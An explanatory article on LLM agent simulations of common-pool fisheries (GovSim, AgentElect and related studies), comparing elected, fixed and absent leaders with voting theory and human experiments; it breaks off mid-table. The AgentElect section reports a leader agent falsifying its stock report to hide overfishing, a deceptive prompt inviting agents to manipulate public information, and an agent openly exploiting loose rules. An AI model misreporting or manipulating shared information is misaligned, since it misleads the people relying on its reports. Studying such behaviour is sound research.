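# Voting and Elected Leaders Among AI Agents: Effects on Group Outcomes

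## Shared resources, leaders and votes in agent simulations

A language-model agent is a language model that researchers prompt to act as one member of a group. The prompt supplies a name, a role, the rules of a small world and a record of past events, and the model outputs a choice or a line of dialogue. Software carries out the choice, adds the result to the record and prompts the model again. Researchers combine several of these agents into a simulated community to study how AI systems behave in groups, and in particular whether electing a leader or voting on rules leaves the group better off.

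Many of the experiments give the agents a common-pool resource, a stock that anyone can draw on but that overuse destroys, such as the fish in a lake. Researchers often start from GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. The original GovSim has no leader and no vote. Later researchers added both and compared the results with a no-leader baseline, the same simulation run without a leader.

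### Why agents overfish

For example, eight agents might share a lake that holds at most 100 units of fish. After each harvest, the remaining fish double, up to that limit. If the agents leave 50 units, the lake is full again by the next round, so they can take 50 units every round indefinitely, or 6.25 each. This is the sustainable share, the most each agent can take while the stock still grows back to capacity.

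Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, give a general formula for this share. With a stock S, a capacity M, a growth factor ρ and k agents, the share is (Sρ − M) / kρ, or zero if that is negative. For the full lake this is (200 − 100) / 16 = 6.25. If the stock drops to 72, the share falls to 2.75. Below 50 it is zero, because the lake could not refill in a single round even if nobody fished.

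Suppose one agent takes 8 units more than its share while the other seven stick to theirs. The lake starts the next round 16 units short, because the missing fish would have doubled. If all eight agents split the shortfall equally, each gives up 2 units. The agent that overfished ends up 6 units ahead, and the other seven each end up 2 behind, or 14 in total. The group loses 8 units overall, but any member could gain 6 by overfishing in the same way while the others stick to their shares.

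The damage adds up quickly when every agent takes even slightly too much. If each agent takes 8 units a round instead of 6.25, the first harvest removes 64 of the lake's 100 units, and the remaining 36 double to 72. The second harvest leaves 8, which double to 16. The third harvest fails because the agents want 64 units and the lake holds only 16.

An agent can overfish out of greed, but also because it gets the arithmetic wrong or expects the others to overfish anyway. Piatti and colleagues point out that even a purely selfish agent has to weigh today's catch against future ones if it cares about the long run. A leader who corrects the arithmetic therefore solves a different problem from one who restrains a greedy member.

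### One month in GovSim

The standard fishery has five agents, named John, Kate, Jack, Emma and Luke, and a lake with a capacity of 100 tons. All five normally run on the same language model. The designers promise the agents $1,000 per ton and instruct each one to optimize its income over many months, in wording chosen not to push the models towards greed or cooperation. Each agent's sustainable share is 10 tons. A run lasts at most twelve months, and the lake collapses permanently if the stock drops below 5 tons.

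Each month goes as follows.

1. Every agent reads the rules and its own key memories, reasons step by step, and privately names a catch between 0 and 100 tons. The software then carries out all five choices at once. If the agents ask for more fish than the lake holds, it hands out the fish unit by unit at random.
2. A "mayor" announces how much each agent caught. The title is misleading: the mayor is a moderator who reads out figures and has no say in policy. The experimenter can also switch the announcement off, which lets agents hide or misstate their catches.
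3. The agents talk in a group chat. Each speaker either closes the conversation or names who should speak next.
4. Each agent writes down anything from the conversation that it should remember for planning, and draws broader conclusions from its stored memories. In one sample memory, the community has agreed on a limit of 10 tons per person. These notes feed into the next month's decision, and meanwhile the remaining fish double.

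Two features of this cycle affect every later comparison. First, the agents fish once before anyone has spoken, so a group can destroy the lake before it has had a chance to cooperate. Second, the agents can use the chat to agree on a limit without a leader or a vote, though nothing stops an agent from promising 10 tons and taking 30. Groups in a no-leader baseline of this kind therefore already have a loose form of self-government through conversation.

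### The 2024 result and later reruns

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models current in early 2024. All but the strongest failed to sustain the shared resource. The best model, GPT-4o, preserved it to the last month in only 53.3% of runs, and small models such as Llama-3-8B never got past the first month.

The "below 54%" success rate is an average across three settings that follow the same mathematics: the fishery, a pasture shared by shepherds, and a river shared by factory owners. In the fishery alone, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo survived all five of their runs. GPT-4o survived one run in five on the pasture and two in five on the river. The main election study also uses the fishery, so readers who take "below 54%" as the success rate for strong models there will overestimate how much room a leader had to help.

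Much of the failure seems to come from bad reasoning. When the researchers asked models to choose a harvest alone, even the best picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Conversation partly compensated for this, since overuse rose by 22% when the researchers removed the chat for the four more successful models. Adding one sentence to tell each agent the catch above which the stock would shrink if everyone took that much also helped, lengthening survival by about four months on average. The researchers call this "universalization", after the moral question "what if everybody does that?"

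Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, reran the fishery with eight of the original models. Limited resources allowed only three runs per model, and they left out the pasture and the river, so their study checks the fishery result but not the 53.3% average. The same models passed and failed as in the original study. Among the newer models they added, DeepSeek-V3 kept the fishery going for all twelve months with a nearly perfect harvest, while GPT-4o-mini's fishery collapsed at once.

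Without the extra sentence, five GPT-4o-mini agents took 20 tons each in the first month and emptied the lake. With it, agents running the same model fished for twelve months and caught the maximum possible amount. There was no election and no leader. If a leader's policy statement contains the right number, the number alone could therefore produce an improvement of this size.

The same team also mixed models within a group. When one GPT-4o-mini agent joined four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it overfished in the first month, then reduced its catch to a sustainable level after the others objected in the chat. These groups survived in every run. With four GPT-4o-mini agents and one DeepSeek-V3 agent, the fishery collapsed within a month or two. Persuasion can therefore work without a formal leader, provided enough fish remain after the first harvest. In another variant, agents had to remove household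 trash instead of catching fish. The researchers describe the two tasks as mathematically equivalent, yet most of the models that had failed with fish lasted the full twelve months with trash. They suggest loss aversion as the reason. The result shows that wording alone can affect survival as much as an institution might.

In work from 2026, newer models manage shared resources better than earlier ones but still fail in some runs. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) ran a four-agent game in which all agents had equal power. GPT-5, o3 and even GPT-4o-mini survived every run, while o4-mini survived 40%. But the game rewards agents partly for what they leave in the pool, which makes restraint more attractive than in GovSim and may explain why GPT-4o-mini did much better than it did there. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026)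 tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a fishery where agents drop out if they cannot cover their basic needs. Fish were plentiful, and the agents could talk but could not make laws. Even so, only 72.5% of runs reached the twelfth round with any agents left.

### Four measures that can disagree

Researchers score these simulations in several ways. Social welfare is the total amount the group harvests before the run ends. Survival time is the number of rounds before the resource collapses, and survival rate is the share of runs that reach the last round. Equality measures how evenly the agents split the harvest. It is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality, so a score of 1 means everyone harvested the same amount. If one agent out of eight harvested everything, the score would be 0.125.

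A group that scores high on one measure may score low on the others. The table below shows six rounds of the earlier eight-agent lake example, with every agent asking for the same catch each round.

| Catch per agent per round | What happens to the lake | Group's total harvest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refills every round | 48 |
| 6 | Refills every round | 288 |
| 7 | Fourth harvest empties it | 184 |
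| 8 | Third harvest empties it | 144 |
| 13 | First harvest empties it | 100 |

Agents that take one unit each survive to the end and share the fish equally, but they end up with less than half as much fish as agents that empty the lake on the first day. Real runs come close to this. In AgentElect, the election experiment by Faulkner and colleagues, one type of 20-agent group lasted five of six rounds on average and harvested 117 units, while leaderless groups that emptied the lake in the first round harvested 100.

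GovSim's own fishery results show a milder version of the same pattern. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo agents survived every run, but the GPT-4o agents caught about 71 tons each out of a possible 120, and the GPT-4-turbo agents about 109. Some agents were overcautious and argued for limits below the sustainable share. Equality scores can mislead in the other direction. The GPT-4o-mini agents that each caught 20 tons and wiped out the lake's fish got a perfect equality score.

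The meaning of "total gain" also differs between papers. The original GovSim tables give it per agent, with a maximum of 120. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses GovSim without communication and reports a total gain of 400, which makes sense only as a sum over the group. Social welfare in the election study is also a group sum.

### What a leader is able to do

"Leader" covers quite different jobs in this literature, and it helps to separate four powers that a leader may hold.

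An elected leader can have the power to propose a policy. In AgentElect, each candidate writes an agenda at the start of a round, and the winner's agenda then guides the harvest, though every agent still decides its own catch. These agents therefore read a plan before they fish for the first time, whereas agents in the original GovSim do not.

Some leaders also have private information. In AgentElect, only the leader sees the true catches and the remaining stock after a harvest. It then writes a report for the others, which may be false. In Borah's simulation, a "boss" sees what three workers take before choosing its own catch. A "king" does too, and in one version it also learns the true size of the pool and tells the others any figure it chooses.

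A leader may also make binding decisions. In Rehm, agents write laws as short computer programs, which the software enforces each round. A law normally needs a majority, but in a "dictator" condition one agent can enact any valid law alone, such as a catch limit that applies to agents who never agreed to it.

Last, a leader may have the right to take more than everyone else. The king has no cap per round and can take everything the others leave, while Borah's boss has the same cap as the workers.

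Most simulated leaders hold several of these powers at once. The AgentElect leader has a policy platform and private information, and the king has private information and a larger claim on the stock. Comparing groups with and without a leader therefore doesn't show which power caused a difference in outcomes. Adding a leader also introduces that leader's character, which experimenters usually write into the prompt and which could affect the outcome too.

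### Voting for a person and voting for a rule

What agents vote on also varies. In AgentElect, they choose among candidates who each have an agenda, and the candidate with the most votes wins. In Rehm's fishery, they vote yes or no on a specific law. Rehm contrasts the two, noting that an AgentElect leader steers through agenda and discussion, so no vote there authorizes a binding action.

Suppose the eight agents sharing the lake elect a candidate whose agenda is 6 units each. If all eight comply, the harvest is 48 and the lake refills. If one agent ignores the agenda and takes 14, the harvest is 56 and the lake does not refill. The election helps only to the extent that it changes what agents choose to do, through persuasion, a shared number to coordinate on, or perhaps some respect for the result. An enforced cap of 6 works without any of these because the software limits each agent to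 6 units.

However, enforcing a cap does not protect the lake if the cap is too high. A majority that passes a cap of 8 and then fishes up to it will empty the lake in the third round, even if every member obeys the rule.

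## What theory and experiments with people predict

Economists and political scientists studied votes over shared resources for decades before anyone tried them with language models. Their theory suggests that a vote could help a fishery, do nothing or make things worse. The worked examples below use GovSim's standard lake, where five agents share 100 tons of fish and can each sustainably catch 10 tons.

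### The middle voter's catch limit

Suppose the five agents vote on a cap that the software will enforce on everyone. Their favourite caps are 6, 9, 10, 14 and 30 tons, and each agent prefers whichever cap is closer to its favourite. A cap of 10 beats every alternative in a head-to-head vote. For example, the agents that want 6, 9 and 10 choose it over 14, and those that want 10, 14 and 30 choose it over 9.

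The median voter theorem goes back to *On the Rationale of Group Decision-making* (Black, 1948). It assumes that preferences are "single-peaked", meaning that each voter has one favourite and likes the other options less the further they lie from it on either side. The middle voter's favourite then wins a simple majority against any other option.

One greedy member can't easily move the median. If the agent that wants 30 tons asks for 100 instead, the median stays at 10, while the average request rises from 13.8 to 27.8. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the median is sustainable. If the favourite caps are 9, 10, 14, 15 and 30, the group adopts the middle member's cap of 14, which is too high for the lake.

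The theorem also needs the options to lie on a single line, so it does not extend to elections in which candidates differ in more than one dimension. For those elections, *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) identifies conditions under which no challenger can beat the average voter's favourite if replacing it requires 64% of the vote. Elections among language-model agents often have more than one dimension, because candidates may differ in character as well as in their catch plans.

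Without a median, majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three voters rank three plans X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. If the group first votes on two of the plans and then puts the winner against the remaining one, the plan that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes determines the outcome.

### The power to write the proposal

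An agenda setter, the member who decides which proposal goes to a vote, can have a lot of power even when voters have single-peaked preferences. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analysed a setter who makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the voters reject it, they get a fallback that the setter does not control. The setter wants as much spending as possible, knows what the voters want and needs half of them to agree.

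The same reasoning applies to a catch limit. Suppose the voters want caps of 6, 9, 10, 14 and 30 tons, the fallback is 4 tons, and the setter wants the highest cap that will pass. The agent that wants 10 will accept anything up to 16, because 16 and 4 are equally far from 10 and Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes. The agents that want 14 and 30 also accept 16, so it passes by three votes to two.

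| Cap if the proposal fails | Highest cap that passes | What happens to the lake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | First harvest empties it |
| 4 | 16 | Second harvest empties it |
| 8 | 12 | Third harvest empties it |
| 10 | None above 10 | Refills every month |

A total fishing ban leads to the fastest collapse here, although it looks like the safest fallback, because the middle voter dislikes it so much that they prefer almost any proposal. Romer and Rosenthal found the same pattern with a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more money voters will approve for a new one. If it is bad enough, they approve more than any of them wanted to spend.

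In an unregulated fishery the fallback is often collapse, which hurts everyone. A leader with the sole right to propose a binding rule could therefore get a majority to accept a plan that heavily favours the leader. Competition for the job might limit this, since a rival candidate could offer voters something better. Romer and Rosenthal raised that possibility but did not resolve it. They also noted that a group with a single proposer has the advantage of always reaching a decision, whereas open majority voting can cycle between options.

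### Unanimity protects everyone and costs a lot

A group can guard against bad proposals by requiring more members to agree. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) compare voting rules by adding the harm a member expects from others' decisions to the time and effort of reaching agreement. The expected harm falls as the rule requires more consent and reaches zero under unanimity, because nobody agrees to be harmed. The time and effort rise with the number of people who must agree, and rise steeply near unanimity. A rational member prefers the rule with the lowest total.

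One example of too little consent is a town where any resident can order road repairs at public expense. Each resident weighs the full benefit of a smooth street against a small share of the bill, so the town spends too much on repairs.

Majority rule reduces the harm but does not remove it. Three of the five agents could pass a law that gives themselves 16 tons each and the other two 1 ton each. The total is 50 tons, so the lake would still refill every month, and a researcher who measured only survival and social welfare would consider the law a complete success.

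Unanimity rules out that law but creates a different problem. One agent can refuse to sign any agreement unless it gets 14 tons and the others accept 9 each. That also adds up to 50, and the other four are better off accepting than letting the lake collapse. A second agent can then do the same. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the book, Buchanan and Tullock argue that under unanimity each voter has a monopoly on something the rest need, and so can gain by holding out. They compare this with towns where a zoning exception needs the consent of 80% of nearby owners. Owners who ask for too much there can be left out, which makes agreement much easier than when everyone must consent.

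If only decision costs mattered, the best rule would be to let one person decide. This is the argument for having a leader, but a leader may harm the others. Because of this risk, the best rule depends on what is being decided. Buchanan and Tullock expect people to want near-unanimity for decisions that could take away their property, and to accept less agreement for routine public services.

Language-model agents don't lose work time when they bargain, so bargaining may be less of a burden for them than for people in some ways. Delay still does harm in a simulation with a fixed number of speaking turns or rounds, because the fish stock keeps shrinking while the agents argue.

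### When the voters share one mistake

Black's theorem and Buchanan and Tullock's analysis concern voters who want different things. Voting can also help people who want the same thing but are unsure how to get it. The question of how much to take from the lake has a correct answer, because the sustainable share does not depend on what anyone prefers.

The classic result is Condorcet's jury theorem from 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that it applies to majority votes on a question with two possible answers and requires assumptions about the voters' competence and independence. In the simplest version, every voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and voters make errors independently of each other. A majority is then more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group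 grows.

Take five independent voters who are each right 60% of the time. The chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 0.683.

If five voters are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 68% of the time. With 25 such voters, it would be right about 85% of the time. If the five voters are perfectly correlated, they are all right or all wrong together, so the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as a single voter.

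Correlated errors matter a great deal for groups made from one model. Five copies have the same weights and training, so they are likely to misread the same rule or make the same arithmetic error. Giving them different names, memories and personalities in their prompts may reduce the correlation but is unlikely to eliminate it. If the five GPT-4o-mini agents that took 20 tons each in Curvo's rerun had voted on a limit instead, they might well have passed a limit of 20 tons each unanimously.

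Partial correlation also limits how accurate a larger group can be. Suppose copies of a model all give the same answer on half of the questions and err independently on the other half, and each copy is right 60% of the time on both halves. A majority vote among five copies is right about 64% of the time. Even a million copies cannot exceed 80%, because on the shared half their vote is still right only 60% of the time. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, shows that a large society with substantial correlation can still find the right answer under a suitable voting rule, as long as the average covariance between voters becomes small as the population grows. Adding different models might reduce that covariance, but it is not obvious that adding more copies of the same model would.

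Voting can also make a group's decisions worse. If five independent voters are each right only 40% of the time, their majority is right about 32% of the time. Piatti's models usually picked an unsustainable harvest when choosing alone. The theorem does not apply directly, because a harvest is not a yes-or-no question, but there is little reason to expect these models to reach a sustainable harvest by voting.

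### People voting on rules

Laboratory experiments with people provide mixed but fairly encouraging support for the theory. In *Collective Choice in the Commons* (Walker and colleagues, 2000), participants anonymously proposed rules for dividing a common-pool resource, then voted on the proposals. Some groups decided by majority and others by unanimity, and a rule that passed bound everyone. Groups with either kind of vote were substantially more efficient than groups without one.

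The two rules benefited different people. According to Hamman, Weber and Woon (2011), in *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, 42% of the proposals that Walker's groups adopted served a minimum winning coalition, the smallest group that can pass a proposal, like the 16-and-1 law in the lake example. Efficiency scores alone would not show this difference in who gained.

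Hauser and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperating with the Future*, tested something very close to a median vote on a catch limit. Groups of five shared a pool of 100 units, and each member could take up to 20. If a group took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for the next group of different people. When members chose individually, groups almost always destroyed the pool, mainly because a minority took far more than a sustainable amount. When each member instead voted for an amount and everyone received the median, groups consistently sustained the pool.

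The median vote stopped the minority from overharvesting and reassured people who were willing to hold back only if others did too. When the vote bound only some members, it no longer sustained the resource. Electing a leader may therefore fail to sustain a shared resource in simulations where each agent still decides its own catch.

The evidence on unanimity is less favourable outside the commons. In Tremewan and Vanberg's (2018) *Voting Rules in Multilateral Bargaining*, three people bargained over a sum of money without a fixed order of proposals. Unanimity led to more costly delay but usually ended in an equal split. Under majority rule, most games ended with two people sharing the money and the third left out. In Sauermann's (2014) public goods experiment, each player was a small group that chose how much to pay into a fund benefiting everyone. Groups that decided by majority contributed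 about as much as individuals, while groups that needed unanimity contributed significantly less. Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025), in *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, found higher group profits under less restrictive voting rules.

These results fit Buchanan and Tullock's account reasonably well. Requiring everyone's consent protects the person who would otherwise be left out, but the group often loses time or money as a result. Walker's commons is the exception, since unanimity also beat having no vote there.

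### People electing someone to decide

Hamman and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the question of elected leaders. They put 216 people into groups of nine and gave each person 100 tokens per period to keep or contribute. Each contributed token paid every member 0.15 tokens, or 1.35 in total. If everyone contributed everything, each person earned 135 tokens, but someone who kept all 100 while the other eight contributed everything earned 220.

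All groups first played five periods of individual choice, and contributions fell from around 45% of the tokens to around 15%. Some groups then elected an "allocator" every period by plurality vote, knowing each member's average contribution so far. The allocator set every member's contribution, including their own, and nobody could refuse. In the other groups, members kept choosing individually. In some groups of each kind, members could chat for 90 seconds before each period.

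Chat alone raised contributions sharply at first, but they fell to about 13% by the twentieth period. Without chat or elections, they fell to about 1%. In groups with elected allocators, average contributions stayed above 85% throughout. Allocators required everyone to contribute fully in 72.8% of their decisions, and in 6.9% they made everyone else contribute while contributing nothing themselves.

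Hamman and colleagues attribute this mainly to whom voters chose. Of the 16 groups with elections, 10 first elected the person who had contributed the most when contributions were voluntary. Voters also punished bad behaviour, re-electing allocators who had imposed full contributions 93.3% of the time, but those who had exempted only themselves 30% of the time.

However, the experiment had no appointed allocators, so groups had either both an election and a central decision-maker with binding power, or neither. The published figures suggest that most of the effect came from that power rather than the election. Allocators who had contributed the most when contributions were voluntary set average contributions of 96.8%, those in the middle 94.8%, and the lowest contributors 69.8%. If each group had drawn its allocator by lot and each type had behaved this way, the average would have been about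 92%, which is about what the elected allocators actually set.

That calculation makes the lottery look better than it should, because good allocators stayed in office and so count many times in the averages, and the prospect of the next vote may have kept some of the others honest. Even so, an appointed allocator with the same powers might have achieved much of the gain, and only a direct comparison could show how much.

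The elections also produced a case of majority tyranny. One allocator proposed in the chat that five members contribute nothing and four contribute everything, noting that "I would always be leader because the vote is 5–4". Each of the five earned 160 tokens, and each of the four earned 60. Allocators who did this were re-elected 60% of the time, so regular elections gave the minority little protection.

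In a second experiment, people could choose each period whether to submit to an elected allocator. Few did when they couldn't chat, and groups contributed 11.4% of their tokens, compared with 60% when they could. An elected leader with real power over volunteers therefore depends on some earlier agreement to accept that power.

People seem to value having a say for its own sake. In Woon (2014), subjects choosing between institutions preferred leaders they could vote out, or deciding for themselves, even though leaders who faced no election would have given them higher expected earnings.

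A leader's powers can also damage cooperation before the leader does anything. Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011) studied this in *Bosses and Kings*, using four-player games without elections. In one version, each player has $10, and every dollar contributed to a common fund becomes $3, which the four share equally. The player who moves last is either a boss or a king. Borah later gave these roles to language-model agents. In this game, a boss can only contribute or hold back, while a king can also take the other three players' tripled contributions.

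If all four players contribute everything, each gets $30. If a boss keeps $10 instead of contributing it, the boss gets $32.50 and the workers get $22.50 each. A selfish king in the same position gets $100 and leaves the "peasants" with nothing, so a peasant who expects this should contribute nothing. Cox and colleagues paired each game with an equivalent one in which players take from a common pool of $120.

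### The same rule, voted in or imposed

A rule might also work better simply because the group chose it. This is hard to test because groups that vote for a rule may already contain more cooperative people. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) found a way to avoid this problem in *Institutions and Behavior*.

In one experiment, 276 students played a prisoner's dilemma in groups of four. Two players earned 50 points each if both cooperated and 40 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 60 and the cooperator earned 10. After ten rounds, each group voted on a fine that would cut the defector's 60 points to 48. A computer then randomly determined whether the votes would count. If they didn't, it randomly determined whether the fine would apply. The players learned whether the fine applied and whether their votes had decided it.

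The experiment compared people who had cast the same vote and faced the same fine. Among those who had voted for the fine, 82% cooperated in the next round if the group had chosen it, against 58% if the computer had imposed it. Among those who had voted against it, the figures were 41% and 42%, so being outvoted made almost no difference to whether they cooperated.

Dal Bó and colleagues found that cooperation was about 55 percentage points higher in groups that had voted for the fine than in groups that had voted it down. They attribute about 36 of those points to the fine itself, 14 to the group having chosen it, and 4 to the different mix of people in the groups.

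The effect of voting may also depend on the task. A follow-up, *The Democracy Effect*, confirmed the result in the original data with a different method, but found no such effect in a task where people's pay did not depend on anyone else's effort. In the original game with the fine in place, cooperating pays only if the other player is more than about 94% likely to cooperate too, so players' expectations of each other matter a great deal. The vote may therefore have worked by making people more confident in each other. Dal Bó and colleagues argue that the information revealed by the vote cannot explain their result, so this confidence would have to come from the shared decision itself.

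Legitimacy may matter most when someone also has to enforce the rule. In a resource-harvesting experiment reported in *Synergistic effects of voting and enforcement on internalized motivation to cooperate* (2015), groups either voted on conservation rules or had rules imposed on them, and either could or could not penalize violators. Cooperation was strongest when groups had both a vote and penalties, and it continued after the penalties ended. Penalties for breaking imposed rules did not have this effect.

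### Four ways a vote could help

Theory and experiments with people point to four routes from a vote to a better outcome. Each needs a different comparison in a simulation.

1. Voters may select a better leader, or remove a bad one. This requires candidates who really differ and voters who can tell them apart. To isolate it, a researcher would compare elected leaders with leaders drawn at random from the same candidates and given the same powers.
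2. A vote may coordinate the group on one plan. Agents who would all accept 10 tons can still fail if each expects the others to take 14. Since an announced number might do the same job, the useful comparison is with a group that receives the winning plan without having voted on it.
3. A vote may bind defectors, as the median vote did in Hauser's experiment. Here the comparison is between an enforced rule and the same rule as mere advice. An enforced rule from an appointed leader should restrain a defector just as well, so this gain belongs to the power behind the vote.
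4. A vote may make a rule feel legitimate, so that members follow it more willingly. Dal Bó's design, with the same rule voted in for some groups and imposed on others, is the natural test. Language models learned from human writing about elections and fairness, so they might show a similar pattern, but an experiment with students cannot establish that they do.

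## A controlled test of elected, fixed and absent leaders

AgentElect, the April 2026 experiment by Faulkner and colleagues, compared groups with elected leaders, fixed leaders and no leaders in the same simulated fishery. On average, groups with elected leaders caught more fish and lasted longer than the other two types. But they differed from the others in several ways besides the vote, and groups with one kind of fixed leader usually did better than those with elected leaders.

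### One round of AgentElect

In an elected group, four agents are candidates and only the others vote, so a group of eight has four voters and a group of twenty has sixteen. Each round represents a month and goes as follows.

1. Each candidate writes an agenda that sets out its principles for sustainable fishing, how it will divide up quotas and how it will enforce them.
2. Each voter reads the agendas in random order, votes for one candidate and gives a reason. The candidate with the most votes wins, and the software breaks ties at random. With four voters, two votes can be enough.
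3. All agents, including the candidates, read the winning agenda and privately choose a catch.
4. The leader alone sees what each agent caught and how much fish is left, and writes a report for the group.
5. The leader opens a discussion of up to 50 messages. Afterwards the agents store what they have learned for the next round.

In a fixed-leader group, one agent leads for the whole run and writes the only agenda. In the no-leader baseline, the agents fish and talk without any agenda or leader's report.

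Candidates often promise fines, suspensions or smaller quotas for agents that overfish, but the simulation has no way to enforce them. In one GPT-4.1 run, a leader, Kate, asked an agent, Jack, why it had caught 10 tons. Jack answered that it would keep seeking the best outcome for itself "as long as the rules are loose".

Leaders can also give in to other agents' demands. In a GPT-4o run, a leader proposed a quota of 4.1 tons each. An agent named Jack, which had caught 20 tons the month before, asked for 6 tons, and several other agents supported the request. The leader raised its proposal to 5 tons and then to 5.5.

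In another run, eight agents tried to take 144 tons from a lake that held 100. In its report, the leader listed every catch correctly, then doubled the lake's initial 100 tons to 200, subtracted 144 and announced that 56 tons remained. An agent could detect this trick by checking the arithmetic, but it could not directly check whether a reported catch was false. The agents may not expect to need such a check, because their general instructions include a promise that everyone's catch will become public.

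### Four kinds of leader

The researchers give each leader a character based on social value orientation, a psychological scale of how much someone values others' rewards relative to their own. They express it as an angle, where an agent at 0 degrees cares only about its own catch and one at 45 degrees cares equally about its own catch and the average catch of the others. An agent with a negative angle wants the others to do worse.

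| Character | Angle in degrees | What the leader aims for |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 57.15 to 90 | Helping others, even at its own expense |
| Prosocial | 22.45 to 57.15 | Good or fair outcomes for itself and others |
| Individualistic | −12.04 to 22.45 | Its own reward, with little interest in others |
| Competitive | −45 to −12.04 | A high reward for itself and low rewards for others |

One sample prosocial leader has an angle of 25.1 degrees. The tangent of that angle is about 0.47, so this leader values a ton for the others at slightly less than half a ton for itself. The model receives the angle with the category's name and description, and the description probably affects its behaviour more than the angle does. The voters have no assigned values and use GovSim's neutral fisher prompt.

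Elected groups have one of three mixes of candidates. A balanced group has one candidate of each character. A lean-altruistic group has one altruistic, two prosocial and one individualistic candidate. A lean-competitive group has one prosocial, two individualistic and one competitive candidate.

### A safe catch can still shrink the lake

In AgentElect, the software draws a new growth factor for the fish each month, with every value between 1 and 3 equally likely. The fish double on average, so eight agents with a full lake can take 6.25 tons each in an average month, but that catch is too large in a month with slower growth.

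Suppose eight agents each take 6 tons of fish from a full lake of 100 tons. The remaining 52 tons refill the lake if the growth factor is 2, but grow to only 62.4 tons if it is 1.2. If the agents then take another 6 tons each, 14.4 tons remain. Even if those fish triple, the lake holds 43.2 tons. The agents want 48, so the third harvest empties it.

Good months can't fully make up for bad ones because the lake never holds more than 100 tons. If the agents leave 50 tons, the lake has a 50% chance of refilling, and its average size after regrowth is 87.5 tons. If they take 5 tons each and leave 60, the chance of refilling rises to 67% and the average size to about 93 tons.

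Several groups in the published transcripts settle on quotas of 5 tons, which leaves some margin in a full lake but can be too much in a depleted one. One group with a fixed prosocial leader had agreed on 5 tons and entered the last round with 76 tons in the lake. At that level, the sustainable share at average growth is only 3.25 tons. A leader could therefore help the group more by recalculating the quota every month than by announcing a single number at the start.

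### The pooled result and its size

Faulkner and colleagues compared eight kinds of group: the three elected mixes, a fixed leader of each character, and no leader. They ran each kind on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with eight agents and up to six rounds. They used a truthful prompt, with instructions to be honest and explain reasoning, and a deceptive prompt, with an invitation to hide reasoning or manipulate public information. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 480 runs, and did another 160 runs with groups of twenty GPT-4.1 agents.

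The researchers report that, across all 640 runs, social welfare was 55.4% higher and survival time was 128.6% longer with elected leaders than with no leader. The gains over fixed leaders were 16.7% in social welfare and 35.5% in survival time. All four differences were statistically significant.

The table shows average social welfare in tons for each setting, with the average number of rounds survived in brackets. "All fixed leaders" is the average over the four characters.

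| Model, group size and prompt | Elected | All fixed leaders | Fixed prosocial only | No leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 8, truthful | 179 (4.5) | 167 (3.8) | 221 (5.8) | 118 (1.9) |
| GPT-4o, 8, deceptive | 168 (4.1) | 153 (3.4) | 197 (5.2) | 118 (1.9) |
| GPT-4.1, 8, truthful | 178 (5.4) | 151 (3.9) | 173 (6.0) | 153 (3.5) |
| GPT-4.1, 8, deceptive | 133 (3.3) | 122 (3.7) | 166 (5.0) | 127 (3.4) |
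| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8, truthful | 213 (5.7) | 190 (4.6) | 224 (6.0) | 114 (5.9) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8, deceptive | 206 (5.8) | 166 (3.8) | 211 (6.0) | 129 (5.2) |
| GPT-4.1, 20, truthful | 161 (5.6) | 131 (3.4) | 173 (6.0) | 100 (1.0) |
| GPT-4.1, 20, deceptive | 134 (3.1) | 118 (2.5) | 135 (4.0) | 100 (1.0) |

The gains calculated from these averages are smaller than the headline figures, which Faulkner and colleagues repeat in their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. With each setting weighted equally, elected groups had about 43% higher welfare and survived about 58% longer than leaderless groups. Compared with groups under fixed leaders, they had about 14% higher welfare and survived about 29% longer.

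Averaging the percentage gains from each setting instead puts the survival gain over leaderless groups at about 122%, much closer to the headline 128.6%. Nearly half of that average comes from the truthful 20-agent setting, where survival rose from 1.0 to 5.6 rounds. Elected groups survive longer on average by either method, but 128.6% is a poor guide to what an election would do in any particular group.

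Leaders also helped the models in different ways. GPT-4o's leaderless groups overfished, and none of their 20 runs reached the sixth round, so leaders helped mostly by preventing collapse. Gemini's leaderless groups already survived well. Under the truthful prompt, they lasted 5.9 rounds but caught only about 2.4 tons per agent per round, far below the 6.25 that a full lake could support. With elected leaders, these groups nearly doubled their total catch but did not last longer.

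With eight GPT-4.1 agents and the deceptive prompt, electing a leader made little difference. Welfare was 133 tons with an elected leader and 127 tons without a leader, and survival time was slightly shorter with the elected leader.

### The right appointed leader did better

The results for GPT-4o under the truthful prompt show what lies behind the averages.

| Type of group | Social welfare | Rounds survived | Runs that reached round six | Equality |
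|---|---|---|---|---|
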